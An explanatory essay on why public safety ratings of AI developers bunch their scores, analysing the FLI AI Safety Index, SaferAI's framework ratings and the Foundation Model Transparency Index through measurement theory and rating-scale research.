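# Ceiling effects and score compression in public ratings of AI developers' safety practices

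## What the ratings measure and what bunched scores are

Outside organisations, mostly nonprofits and university groups, publish safety ratings of the companies building the most capable AI models. They collect what each company has published or disclosed about its safety work, judge it against a list of criteria, and give the company a grade, a percentage or a count. The scores are often close together, which makes it hard to tell what a small gap means, if anything.

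The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) is a clear case of bunched scores. A panel of eight experts graded eight companies on a scale from 0 (an F) to 4.3 (an A+). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all scored above 2. The other five scored within 0.19 points of each other, less than 5% of the scale: xAI at 1.17, Z.ai at 1.12, Meta at 1.10, DeepSeek at 1.02 and Alibaba Cloud at 0.98. The institute wrote that these five "cluster closely together". xAI and DeepSeek both received a D although their scores differ by 0.15 points, while Alibaba Cloud, only 0.04 points below DeepSeek, received a D-.

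Two of these five companies, xAI and Meta, had published a safety framework, which is a developer's policy for identifying and managing severe risks from its models. The other three had not. The five companies' scores may be bunched because the companies are alike, or because the scale is too coarse at that end to separate them.

### The main ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, now publishes its index twice a year. Reviewers read evidence files in six domains, from tests for dangerous capabilities to whistleblowing policies, and give each company a letter grade in each domain. The institute averages the reviewers' grades into domain scores, then averages those into an overall score. The index is the broadest of the ratings because it covers written policies, disclosures, conduct such as lobbying, and model behaviour, as measured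 by standard safety tests.

SaferAI, a nonprofit specialising in AI risk management, rates only developers' written safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria. They left out research papers and model cards (the documents that describe a particular model and its tests), partly because large companies publish far more of these than small ones.

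The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and several other universities, has 100 yes-or-no items on whether a company has disclosed enough about matters such as the sources of its training data or the computing power it used. A company earns a point for disclosing a practice, whether or not the practice is good. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers thirteen companies. Some wrote their own transparency reports for it, and the researchers gathered the information on six others.

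Scorecards and pledge trackers tend to be smaller efforts. In 2023 Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the safety policies of six companies with 42 practices that the UK government had recommended, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each. Zach Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, which gives companies percentage scores for what they do to avert catastrophic risks. He seems to trust the scores less than the evidence behind them. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote, "I don't feel great about the numbers", and said he mostly saw the site as a collection of information.

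Pledge trackers check whether companies have kept their promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, assessed whether each company had kept every part of the promise and found that most had not. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* simply lists the companies that have published a framework, with links and dates. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, does not present the list as a rating, but readers can easily use it as one because a company is either on it or not.

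### Rubrics, anchors and the ways scores bunch

A rubric is the set of written criteria and levels that a rater uses to turn evidence about a company into a score. Each item in it is an indicator, which SaferAI calls a criterion. One of SaferAI's criteria is that a company's framework defines a risk tolerance, the most risk the company is willing to accept, for every type of risk it covers. A company could state its tolerance for biological weapons as a number of deaths or as a described scenario.

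An anchor describes what a company must do to earn a particular score on the scale. In SaferAI's rubric, a criterion earns 10% if the framework "barely" acknowledges it, 50% if it is "moderately addressed with decent information", and 100% if the company fulfils it to the highest possible standard. Large steps between anchors can cause bunching, because companies with quite different practices can land on the same one. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between "partially" (25%) and "moderately" (50%) is not always sharp, and that reasonable evaluators might disagree about it.

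A ceiling effect occurs when scores bunch at the top of a scale because the scale has no room for anything better. One of the 42 practices in the 2023 scorecard was to conduct research to advance AI safety, and all six companies met it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suspected that the government had worded the item too broadly. They had noticed differences in this area and singled out OpenAI's safety research as excellent, but the item couldn't show those differences because every company had full marks. The METR list has the same limitation by design. Anthropic and Cohere both appear on it, although SaferAI placed Anthropic's framework at the top of its table, with 34%, and Cohere's at the bottom, with 8%.

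A floor effect is the equivalent problem at the bottom of the scale, where scores bunch together because there are no lower grades to separate weak performers. In the December 2025 index, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud each scored 0.00 for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling future AI systems more capable than people. An average of zero means that every reviewer who graded the domain gave an F. If one company had done slightly less than the other, no reviewer could have given it a lower grade.

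Score compression is broader than a ceiling effect. Scores are compressed when they occupy a narrower part of the scale than the real differences between companies warrant, whether or not they are near either end. In December 2025, xAI scored 2.20 for information sharing and Meta scored 0.85, a gap of more than a full letter grade. Meta did better on current harms, the domain that includes the safety tests, scoring 1.33 to xAI's 0.57. After the institute averaged all six domains, the two companies were 0.07 points apart.

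That average is defensible if xAI and Meta are about equally bad overall, in different ways. Their nearly equal totals are then correct, and the mistake is reading a total as a description of the company. Bunching is visible in a table of scores, but calling it compression requires evidence about the companies that the totals don't contain.

### Fixed standards and comparison with peers

An absolute anchor describes a fixed standard of practice that does not depend on how other companies do. A relative anchor, such as "best in the industry", compares a company with its peers.

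The main ratings use strict, fixed standards. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed serious risks for decades. They describe the criteria as an aspirational benchmark and expected low scores. The Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers grading scales based on absolute standards, so that expectations don't vary with a company's size or home country. How strict those standards are in practice depends on the reviewers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* cautions that the panel includes prominent researchers and advocates who share significant concerns about advanced AI. Those concerns may well be justified, but a demanding panel will tend to put much of the industry near the bottom of the scale, where there is less room to tell companies apart.

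Grading companies against their peers would spread the scores out, because some company must always rank first and another last. But it would also hide any change that the whole industry makes together. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, four leading companies had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models came close to certain danger points. If all the leading companies did this at once, a purely relative scale could leave their grades unchanged.

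The two kinds of anchor are harder to separate in practice than in principle. A reviewer assessing eight files will compare them, regardless of the instructions. The July 2026 edition makes relative judgements when it credits Anthropic with a "comparatively detailed safety framework" and Z.ai with being more transparent than its Chinese peers.

### Rival readings of a cluster

In December 2025, five companies scored within a fifth of a point of one another. One possible explanation is that the rubric is too coarse, or combines its parts in a way that cancels real differences. The December domain scores for xAI and Meta support this explanation, and the July 2026 edition gives it some support too. In that edition the same five companies ranged from 0.47 to 1.32, more than four times the earlier spread, on the same scale and with nearly the same indicators. The low end of the scale evidently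 has room for differences when reviewers see them. But the wider spread does not prove that the December scores were compressed, because the companies had changed their practices in the meantime, the institute had added two indicators, and two reviewers had left the panel and one had joined.

Bunched scores may also mean that the companies really are alike. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, argue this about a different cluster. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, ended up together in the exact middle of their ranking. The researchers suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one, so they all disclose about the same amount. If so, the bunching reflects the industry's incentives, and a finer rubric would mostly add noise.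 DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud may likewise be alike on safety frameworks. Both scored 0.55 in that domain, and since neither had published a framework, it is hard to see why a reviewer would have scored them differently.

The remaining possibility is that outsiders see too little to tell whether the companies differ. The Future of Life Institute concedes that, because companies control what they disclose, it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. As of December 2025, xAI and Z.ai had answered the institute's survey, while Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had not, so reviewers had unequal evidence even within the cluster. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company with strong internal practices and sparse documents may score below one with weaker practices and clearer documents. A score can also be too high, because a company may fail to do what its documents promise.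 For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

These explanations for bunched scores call for different responses. A better rubric helps only if the evidence already contains differences between companies that the current rubric misses. If the evidence is missing, only more disclosure or an independent audit will help. If the companies are alike, the scores don't need fixing. Most clusters probably have a mixture of these causes.

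### Who reads the scores

Journalists are the most visible readers of the ratings, and they need a ranking. The Independent reported that Chinese companies had the lowest overall grades in December 2025, with Alibaba Cloud "coming just behind DeepSeek", a gap of 0.04 points. The headline of *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), a story carried by Fortune, named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI as having some of the worst grades possible for existential safety, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also had an F in that domain. The raters encourage this focus on rank. Their main findings in July 2026 included Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth and xAI's fall from fourth to seventh, although only 0.07 points had separated fourth and sixth place in December. When scores are bunched, the press cannot tell whether a change in rank reflects a real change in a company's position.

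Stelling and colleagues expect investors to use such ratings to judge their exposure to AI risks, and firms that build on a developer's models to use them to judge what liabilities they might inherit. Staff at the trade publication eWeek, in *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), treated the grades as a matter of vendor governance and warned that they do not certify how safely a model performs in use. A customer who went by the overall score in December 2025 would have placed xAI slightly ahead of DeepSeek, but on current harms, which may be what that customer cares about most, DeepSeek scored 1.67 and xAI 0.57.

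Legislators get ideas from the ratings about what to require. Wan and colleagues report that the first edition of their index influenced the transparency rules of the EU's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress. A California law, SB 53, now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own safety framework. A legislator who sees only that a dozen companies have published frameworks may conclude that voluntary commitments are working. Ratings that showed differences in quality would identify which companies have promised something specific enough to enforce. They would also show that a stricter rule is feasible, because at least one company already follows it.

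Companies also read their own grades, and the raters rely on this. The Future of Life Institute says it wants to create reputational pressure to meet higher standards. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute and so is not a neutral source, told Axios that its survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions. Wan and colleagues found stronger evidence from 2024, when companies set up internal processes to prepare their transparency reports. This pressure works only if better practice raises the score. In December 2025, Meta's framework put it about one letter grade ahead of DeepSeek in the domain that covers frameworks. That lead came to 0.18 points when averaged over six domains, and Meta's poor mark for information sharing cancelled most of it.

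## How measurement theory explains bunched scores

Psychometricians, who study measurement by tests and questionnaires, have dealt with bunched scores for decades. An exam is no use for choosing among students if they all get 95% or all get 5%. Most of the same reasoning applies to safety ratings, with companies in place of students and indicators in place of exam questions. Some of the statistical methods don't apply, because they need hundreds of test-takers and there are only about a dozen companies to rate.

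### Indicators that separate nobody

If a share p of companies earns the point on a yes-or-no indicator, the variance of the scores, a measure of their spread, is p(1 − p). The variance is highest, at 0.25, when half the companies pass, and it is zero when all pass or all fail.

An indicator separates two companies only if one earns the point and the other doesn't. Eight companies make 28 pairs. If four earn the point, the indicator separates 4 × 4 = 16 of those pairs. If only one earns it, the indicator separates 7 pairs, all involving that company, and doesn't help order the other seven. If none earns it, the indicator separates no pairs.

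Indicators that everyone fails also squeeze percentage scores together. Suppose a rubric has 100 one-point indicators, no company earns a point on 40 of them, and two companies score 30% and 45%. If the rater deleted those 40 indicators, the scores would rise to 50% and 75%, and the gap would grow from 15 percentage points to 25. But the rater would have learned nothing new about the companies, which would still differ by 15 points on the remaining 60 indicators. To separate bunched companies, a rubric needs indicators that some of them pass and others fail.

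### Why difficulty matters

Few indicators are quite unanimous, so it helps to know how much is lost when an indicator is merely very hard. Item response theory, a family of statistical models for tests, gives an answer. Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test prompts. They used the two-parameter model:

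P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

For a company rating, P is the chance that a company earns the point on an indicator, θ (theta) is the company's overall level of safety practice, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The indicator's difficulty, b, is on the same scale as θ, and a company whose θ equals b has a 50% chance of earning the point. The indicator's discrimination, a, determines how steeply that chance rises with θ near b. The model uses probabilities because two companies at the same overall level will not have adopted exactly the same practices.

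A second formula gives the indicator's information, which measures how precisely it locates a company at a given level:

I = a²P(1 − P)

The expression P(1 − P) has the same form as the variance above, but here P is one company's chance of passing, not the share of companies that pass. If the model holds, the information from separate indicators can be summed, and the standard error of a company's estimated level (how far off the estimate typically is) is one divided by the square root of that sum.

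Suppose a = 1 and there are two companies, a weaker one at level 0 and a stronger one at level 1. One rubric has 20 indicators of difficulty 3, far above both companies' levels. Another has 20 indicators of difficulty 0.5, halfway between them.

| | Difficulty 3 | Difficulty 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker company's expected score per indicator | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Stronger company's expected score per indicator | 0.12 | 0.62 |
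| Expected totals out of 20 | 0.9 and 2.4 | 7.6 and 12.4 |
| Information per indicator, halfway between the companies | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Chance that the stronger company gets the higher total | about 70% | about 92% |

The companies are equally far apart in both cases, but on the hard rubric their expected totals differ by only 1.4 points, and three times in ten the stronger company ties with the weaker one or scores below it. Each hard indicator carries 0.07 units of information, compared with 0.25 for a well-placed one, so a rater would need about 3.6 times as many hard indicators for the same precision. It would take 72 hard indicators to match the precision of 20 well-placed ones, more than the 65 criteria in SaferAI's entire rubric.

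Indicators of difficulty −2 would be too easy for these two companies by as much as the hard ones are too difficult, so both would score near the top.

Defining a hard indicator more sharply doesn't solve the problem. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains that information is highest when an item's difficulty is close to the test-taker's level, and that greater discrimination adds little elsewhere. In the example above, it makes the problem worse. Doubling the discrimination *a* to 2 quadruples the indicator's information for a company at level 3, but halfway between the two weak companies the information falls from 0.07 to 0.03, because a sharper definition of an excellent practice makes it clearer that neither of them has it.

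Indicators that a company can pass without having the practice also provide less information. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) calculates how many more items a test needs when people may use AI, so that someone without the skill still has some chance, c, of passing an item. For people whose skill matches the item's difficulty, the test needs (1 + c)/(1 − c) times as many items as it would if c were zero. That is 1.5 times as many when c is 0.2 and three times as many when c is 0.5. A disclosure indicator that a company can satisfy with a vague paragraph has much the same flaw. The loss of information is greatest for companies below the item's difficulty, because those that do nothing and those that do a little both pass at about the rate c.

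### Averages that cancel

Even well-placed indicators can produce bunched totals if the companies have different strengths, as xAI and Meta did in December 2025. For example, if one company scores 3 and 1 in two domains and another scores 1 and 3, both average 2.

A company's high and low scores rarely cancel out so neatly in practice, but averaging still compresses the results considerably. If scores in six domains were uncorrelated, averaging them would shrink the typical spread between companies to 1/√6, or 41%, of the spread within a single domain. If every pair of domains had a correlation of 0.5, so that companies good at one thing tended to be good at others, the averages would keep 76% of the spread.

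Rivera and colleagues found that models which were better at refusing harmful requests were worse at answering harmless requests that looked harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. An unweighted average of the two measures hides this trade-off, because a model that refuses more of everything gains on one measure and loses on the other, and its average may hardly move.

Averaging reviewers' grades can cancel out differences between companies in the same way. One reviewer might care most about published evidence and grade two companies 3 and 1, while another cares most about corporate governance and grades them 1 and 3. Both companies then average 2, although neither reviewer thinks they are alike. This can happen in the Future of Life Institute's ratings because its reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator counts within a domain.

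Ordinary mistakes by reviewers also compress scores, because errors at either end of a scale can only move a score towards the middle. Suppose eight reviewers use a scale from 0 to 4 to grade one company that deserves a 4 and another that deserves a 0. If two of the eight misjudge each company by two points, the averages become 3.5 and 0.5, and a true gap of 4 points shrinks to 3.

### Cut-offs and uneven steps

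Safety practice varies more or less continuously, but a reviewer has to choose a letter or a level. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt et al., 2026) describes this step for Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project in which experts rate countries' political institutions. In the model, each expert perceives a country's true level with some error, then compares that perception with personal cut-offs. An expert gives a 3 if the perceived level lies between their cut-offs for a 3 and a 4. These cut-offs can differ, so one expert may choose "somewhat" and another "mostly" for the same perceived level. Five experts who all give a country a 3 for freedom from political killings may therefore still disagree about how free of them it is.

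Cut-offs hide some small gaps and inflate others. If two companies are 0.1 points apart and each letter grade covers a third of a point, there is about a 30% chance that a cut-off falls between them and makes the gap look like a full step, more than three times its real size. The other 70% of the time, they get the same grade and the gap disappears. With whole letters, each one point wide, the gap would disappear 90% of the time.

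Averaging scores from reviewers who use different cut-offs can recover some of the lost detail. Suppose two companies deserve 1.2 and 1.8, but reviewers can give only a 1 or a 2. If all five reviewers require a level of 1.0 for a 2, both companies average 2. If their cut-offs are instead 1.0, 1.3, 1.5, 1.7 and 2.0, the weaker company gets a 2 from one reviewer and the stronger gets a 2 from four, so the averages match the deserved scores of 1.2 and 1.8. These cut-offs were chosen to make the averages exact, but the principle is general. Training reviewers to use identical cut-offs therefore removes one kind of noise but can make bunching worse. Experiments are needed to show how real reviewers use scales.

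Levels can also be unevenly spaced. On SaferAI's scale, the step from "barely" to "partially" is worth 15 percentage points, and the step from "partially" to "moderately" is worth 25. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, a company that moved up one level on ten of them would gain 2.3 percentage points from the first step or 3.8 from the second. The larger gain reflects a judgement that the second improvement is bigger. If that judgement is wrong, the rubric compresses differences among the weakest companies.

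### How large a gap has to be

A panel's average estimates the average that a very large number of similar experts would give. Its standard error is s/√n, where n is the number of reviewers and s is the standard deviation of their grades for the same company, roughly how far a typical reviewer is from the average. To compare two companies, the rater has to allow for error in both averages. By convention, a gap is distinguishable from chance if it exceeds 1.96 × s × √(2/n). Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty.

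| Reviewers | Gap needed if s = 0.3 | Gap needed if s = 0.5 | Gap needed if s = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| 7 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.62 |

These figures assume that each reviewer's grades for the two companies are unrelated. In practice a strict reviewer marks both down, and the strictness cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. With seven reviewers, s at 0.5, and a correlation of 0.5 between the two companies' grades, the gap needed falls from 0.52 to 0.37. It rises to 0.46 if the rater has to estimate the disagreement from those same seven reviewers, which is the realistic case.

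Grant agencies have the same problem. Kaplan, Lacetera and Kaplan (2008), in *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review*, examined a proposal that at least four reviewers should score each application to the US National Institutes of Health. Assuming a standard deviation of 1 on a five-point scale, they calculated that four reviewers could estimate an application's average score to within about one point. Precision of 0.1 would take 384 reviewers, and precision of 0.01, which the agency's scores implied, would take almost 40,000. Their formula covers the error in a single average, so comparing two applications with the same precision would take about twice as many reviewers for each.

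Kaplan and colleagues took their standard deviation from undergraduates scoring short film proposals, since nobody had collected suitable data from scientists. Experts reading a detailed evidence file may well agree more than the undergraduates did. The film data still show how unstable ranks can be when averages are close. Five proposals averaged between 3.46 and 3.64, and their order kept changing as the researchers added reviewers one at a time. One proposal started near the bottom and settled in first place only after 25 reviewers.

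Snell (2015), in *Menage a Quoi?*, resampled repeated reviews from a Canadian fellowship competition and found that five reviewers per application was a practical optimum. This is the point at which adding another reviewer stops being worthwhile, and it doesn't imply that five reviewers can separate two applications with nearly equal scores.

Nobody outside the Future of Life Institute can calculate the margin of error for its index, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Seven experts graded the July 2026 edition, but not every expert graded every domain. As a rough estimate, suppose that four reviewers graded each of the six domains and that their grades within a domain had a standard deviation of 0.5. If a reviewer's errors in different domains were unrelated, two overall scores would have to differ by about 0.3 to be distinguishable. If a reviewer's error for a company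 were the same in all six domains, averaging the domains would not reduce it, and the scores would have to differ by about 0.7.

The nine overall scores in July were 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI, 2.01 for Google DeepMind, 1.32 for Meta, 0.88 for Z.ai, 0.87 for Alibaba Cloud, 0.65 for xAI, 0.47 for DeepSeek and 0.33 for Mistral. Only three of the eight gaps between neighbours meet a threshold of 0.3: Anthropic to OpenAI, Google DeepMind to Meta, and Meta to Z.ai. None meets a threshold of 0.7, and only the gap between Google DeepMind and Meta comes close. The institute would need about 19,000 reviewers to confirm the 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in a single domain with the same standard deviation.

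Under the stricter rule in V-Dem's *Methodology*, a difference between two country scores counts when their confidence intervals don't overlap. With 95% intervals, this rule would raise the gap needed for seven reviewers from 0.52 to 0.74.

A standard error reflects only how much the reviewers disagree. If they all share a bias or read the same incomplete file, the average can be wrong even when the standard error is small.

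### Telling an artefact from real similarity

Even when the gap between two developers' scores is too small to measure, their practices may still differ in ways the rubric doesn't capture. Several checks can help determine whether they do, though none is conclusive alone.

The quickest test for a floor or ceiling effect is to count scores at the extremes. Health researchers commonly diagnose one when more than 15% of respondents get the lowest or highest possible score. *A Thai version of the Michigan hand questionnaire (Thai MHQ)* explains that so many scores at one end mean the questionnaire lacks extreme items. But counting only perfect scores can miss the problem. In *Translation, Cultural Adaptation, and Psychometric Properties of the Danish Version*, a study of a questionnaire about blood-thinning treatment, 10.3% of patients gave the top score, which is below the 15% threshold, but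 43.1% were so close to the top that the scale could not have detected an improvement in any one of them.

The 15% rule is too crude for a sample of nine companies, since one company is 11% of the sample and two are 22%. A better check is to count the indicators on which all the companies, or all but one, get the same result. If most indicators are like this, the rubric is unlikely to separate the companies.

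A Wright map is a visual way to make the same check. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) recommends item response methods for AI benchmarks and describes the map as a chart that places test-takers and items on one scale. If five companies sit together at a level where the rubric has no indicators, the bunching may be an artefact. If the rubric has many indicators there and the companies still get the same results, they are probably alike.

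These checks need a score for every company on every indicator. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing such data for AI benchmarks and gives examples from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. One question had a discrimination of 0.84, meaning that success on it closely tracked performance on the rest of the exam. Two others had discrimination near or below zero, and some models that did well on the rest of the exam did worse on them. An indicator with discrimination that low adds noise to a total score. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers grade whole domains, so its index has no indicator scores to examine.

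When two companies have the same average grade, the spread of reviewers' grades helps show how alike they are. If every reviewer gives both companies a D, the companies are alike as far as the evidence and the scale can show. If each company's grades range from F to B, the averages may match only because of who was on the panel. Agreement on an F is an exception because of the floor effect. Two companies can both get an F from every reviewer even if one is worse, since the scale has no lower grade.

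An outside measure can show whether companies with equal scores differ in a way the rubric should have captured, but only if the measure is reasonably independent. The Future of Life Institute's safety frameworks domain borrows SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence, although the institute's own reviewers do the scoring. Agreement between the two ratings on safety frameworks is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between independent ratings would be.

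A weak correlation between two safety ratings also need not mean that they measure different things, because random error in each score pulls the correlation towards zero. Xu and Hernández-Perlines (2026), in *A widely used corporate digital-transformation index is not fully measurement-invariant*, audited an index that scores Chinese companies by counting digital-economy terms in their annual reports, and compared it with a separate set of technology keywords. The published-style totals correlated at only 0.53, but the underlying traits, estimated with a model that allows for measurement error, correlated at 0.78. Noise in the totals could account for the whole difference.

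The most direct check is to score the same evidence more finely. For safety frameworks, Stelling and colleagues give a score, supporting quotes and their reasoning for each of 780 combinations of company and criterion, so a second team could rescore them without collecting anything new. Seven new reviewers, unaware of the published scores, could read the evidence on two companies with bunched scores and each pick the better one. If the companies were alike and the reviewers picked at random, all seven would agree only 1.6% of the time. Six or more would agree 12.5% of the time, so a six-to-one split is suggestive at best. Unanimity would be good evidence that the original rubric had missed a difference, unless the reviewers all favored something irrelevant, such as longer documents.

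### Too few companies for the models

Item response models need far more test-takers than there are AI developers. *Psychometric evaluation of the 28-item coping orientation to problems experienced inventory* cites a minimum of 250 to 500 respondents for the two-parameter model. In the simulations in *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions*, estimates of item difficulty had acceptable errors only with samples of at least 500, and the calculation was prone to fail altogether with 25 or 50 test-takers.

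Estimating how well each item discriminates was difficult even with 192 language models. Rivera and colleagues split the models into two halves, picked the 25 most discriminating items in one half and checked them in the other. On one benchmark, those items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination, or 68% after the researchers added assumptions to rule out extreme values. SaferAI's ratings would provide only twelve scores per criterion, one for each company, from which to estimate both its difficulty and its discrimination. Any estimates would mostly reflect the software's starting assumptions.

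Simpler statistics are also imprecise with so few companies. If an indicator has a correlation of 0.5 with the rest of a rubric across twelve companies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.8. A rater who deleted indicators for poor discrimination on such evidence would often delete good ones.

V-Dem needs only about five experts per country and year because it has ratings for enough countries and years to estimate how strict and how reliable each expert is. Pooling several editions of a safety index would add some data, but much less than it seems, because each edition rates the same companies on much the same policies.

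So the objection rules out fitting an item response model to the published ratings, but the model can still guide design. A rater can judge without any software that a criterion is far beyond what the weaker companies do, and the worked example shows roughly how much information is lost as a result. Counting separated pairs and calculating the standard error of a panel's average don't depend on the model.

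### Whether an index measures one thing

A more basic dispute is about what a total score means. Under the two-parameter model, each company has one underlying level, θ, that affects its scores on all the indicators, much as a person's vocabulary affects their answers to every question on a word test. Psychometricians call this a reflective model. In a formative model, the indicators together define the concept, and there need not be an underlying level that causes them.

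MacCoun (2013), in *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses*, explains the difference with a puzzle from psychiatry. Experts argued for years over which symptoms belonged on the official checklist for addiction, yet analysts kept reporting that the checklist measured a single trait. If it did, the symptoms should have been more or less interchangeable, leaving little to argue about. MacCoun thinks a formative model better describes how the experts built the list, and calls the result "measurement by fiat". His example is professional accreditation, where an authority decides that a degree, some years of experience and an exam pass together make someone qualified.

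Safety ratings look a lot like accreditation. SaferAI's criteria and the Future of Life Institute's six domains reflect each organization's view of what a responsible developer does. A company could have excellent whistleblower protection and poor tests for dangerous capabilities without a hidden trait explaining either. Kruasom (2026) explains in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* that formative indicators need not correlate with each other, that internal consistency does not test their validity, and that leaving one out can change the meaning of the index. On this view, a rater should keep an indicator that every company fails if the practice matters, because deleting it for not distinguishing between companies would lower the standard.

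Other index makers do rely on test theory. The OECD calculated Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that rises as the items in a scale become more closely correlated, for its index of fiscal advocacy, and inferred from the result that the variables capture the same underlying concept. That inference is weak because items can correlate for other reasons, as MacCoun's puzzle shows. Political scientists have made better use of the theory by estimating how uncertain an index is. In *Democracy as a latent variable*, Treier and Jackman treated democracy as a hidden trait behind the widely used Polity indicators and found considerable measurement error, enough to affect studies that used the scores.

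Evidence on AI models' behaviour suggests that safety is several traits rather than one. Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the variation across their eight benchmarks, while three explained 77%. There are too few companies to run the same analysis on corporate practices, but whistleblower policies and capability tests have less in common than two sets of test prompts do.

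Raters who accept the formative view still have to justify their ranking, because a league table gives equal totals equal standing, whatever the raters believe about hidden traits. Xu and Hernández-Perlines take a similar approach in their audit. They say that their data cannot settle whether the digital-transformation index is reflective or formative, and they test only its users' assumption that scores are comparable across firms. Their sample of 5,267 firms was large enough to test this properly. The raw totals put one broad sector ahead of the other by 0.06 standard deviations. When they fitted a model that let one of the six components carry a different weight in each sector, the order reversed, with a gap of 0.13.

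## Experiments on how people use rating scales

For about a century, psychologists have studied how people use rating scales, mostly in workplaces where supervisors rate their staff. They wanted to know why so many employees got nearly the same rating and whether a better rating form would help.

### Scales with written examples

In 1963 Patricia Smith and Lorne Kendall published a method for building behaviourally anchored rating scales, whose anchors are examples of what a worker at each level would do. Staff who know the job write examples of good and bad work. A second group sorts the examples by the quality each illustrates, and the developers drop any that group members sort differently. Judges then place the remaining examples on the scale, and only those they agree on become anchors. The finished scales usually have five to nine points, according to the National Research Council's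 review of performance appraisal research, *Pay for Performance* (1991). SaferAI's 50% level, "moderately addressed with decent information", gives a reviewer much less guidance than an example of a framework at that level would.

All this work produced only small gains. In *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed* (1974), pairs of supervisors at two large hospitals rated 24 groups of nurses on a Smith-Kendall scale and a simpler numbered one, and agreed with each other slightly more on the Smith-Kendall scale. In *Behavior-Based Versus Trait-Oriented Performance Ratings* (1975), Borman and Dunnette had 23 US Navy officers rate their subordinates on anchored scales, the same scales without the anchors, and scales for personal traits. The anchored scales did somewhat better on three of four measures, but the choice of format never explained more than 5% of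 the variation.

Schwab, Heneman and DeCotiis reviewed the early comparisons in 1975 and found little reason to think that anchored scales were better than the alternatives. In 1980 Frank Landy and James Farr proposed a moratorium on research into rating formats. Landy later wrote that they had considered hundreds of articles. The National Research Council also concluded that format has very little effect, as long as the dimensions and anchors are clearly defined. That condition matters because in some of the comparisons the researchers had used Smith and Kendall's method to define the dimensions for both scales, which gave the plain scale most of the method's benefit.

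Hoffman, Gorman and colleagues (2012), in *Evidence for the Effectiveness of an Alternative Multisource Performance Rating Methodology*, raise a more serious objection to the pessimistic reviews. Most of the early studies preferred whichever format produced less leniency (ratings higher than the work deserves) and less halo (an overall impression that influences every rating). But these studies usually had no independent measure of what the employees deserved, and high ratings are correct if the employees are good. Later research found that these supposed errors are only weakly related to accuracy. Treating bunched safety scores as proof of a bad rubric is a similar mistake.

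To measure accuracy directly, Hoffman and colleagues randomly assigned 151 students to three groups. One group used a rating form with examples of effective and ineffective behaviour, another used a plain form after 45 minutes of training, and a control group used the plain form after a general video about appraisal. Everyone watched two recordings of a manager meeting a subordinate and rated the manager on five dimensions, from 1 to 5. Three trained assessors had agreed on target scores. The control group's average rating missed the target average by 0.71 points, compared with 0.63 for the group with examples and 0.56 for the trained group. On five accuracy measures combined, the examples explained about 18% of the variation and the training about 19%.

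Their field study bears more directly on bunching. Bosses and subordinates rated 321 managers, some before and some after the researchers added definitions and examples to the form. The spread of ratings grew in 13 of 14 comparisons, by about 15% on average, and stayed the same in the other. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the two versions covered different managers in different years and the form had changed in other ways.

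Examples on a rating scale can also mislead raters. In *Behavioral Anchors as a Source of Bias in Rating*, people watched lectures and rated them on scales whose anchors did not represent the lecturer's overall performance. Ratings moved towards those anchors, whether people had read the scale before the lectures or only afterwards. The researchers concluded that anchors probably distort what people recall rather than what they notice. A company that has a whistleblowing policy and little else might therefore score too high on a safety rubric that gives "publishes a whistleblowing policy" as its example of good governance.

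### The wording and spacing of levels

Ratings depend on where a scale's levels are set as well as how clearly they are worded. French-Lazovik and Gibson (1984), in *Effects of verbally labeled anchor points on the distributional parameters*, asked why performance ratings so often cluster near the top. They found that the usual labels are more negative than their designers believe, so raters have only the upper end of the scale for ordinary work. Labels fitted to the real range of performance changed both the average rating and the shape of the distribution. A safety rubric that uses standards from aviation or nuclear power can have the opposite problem, where only its lower levels are useful for distinguishing between AI developers.

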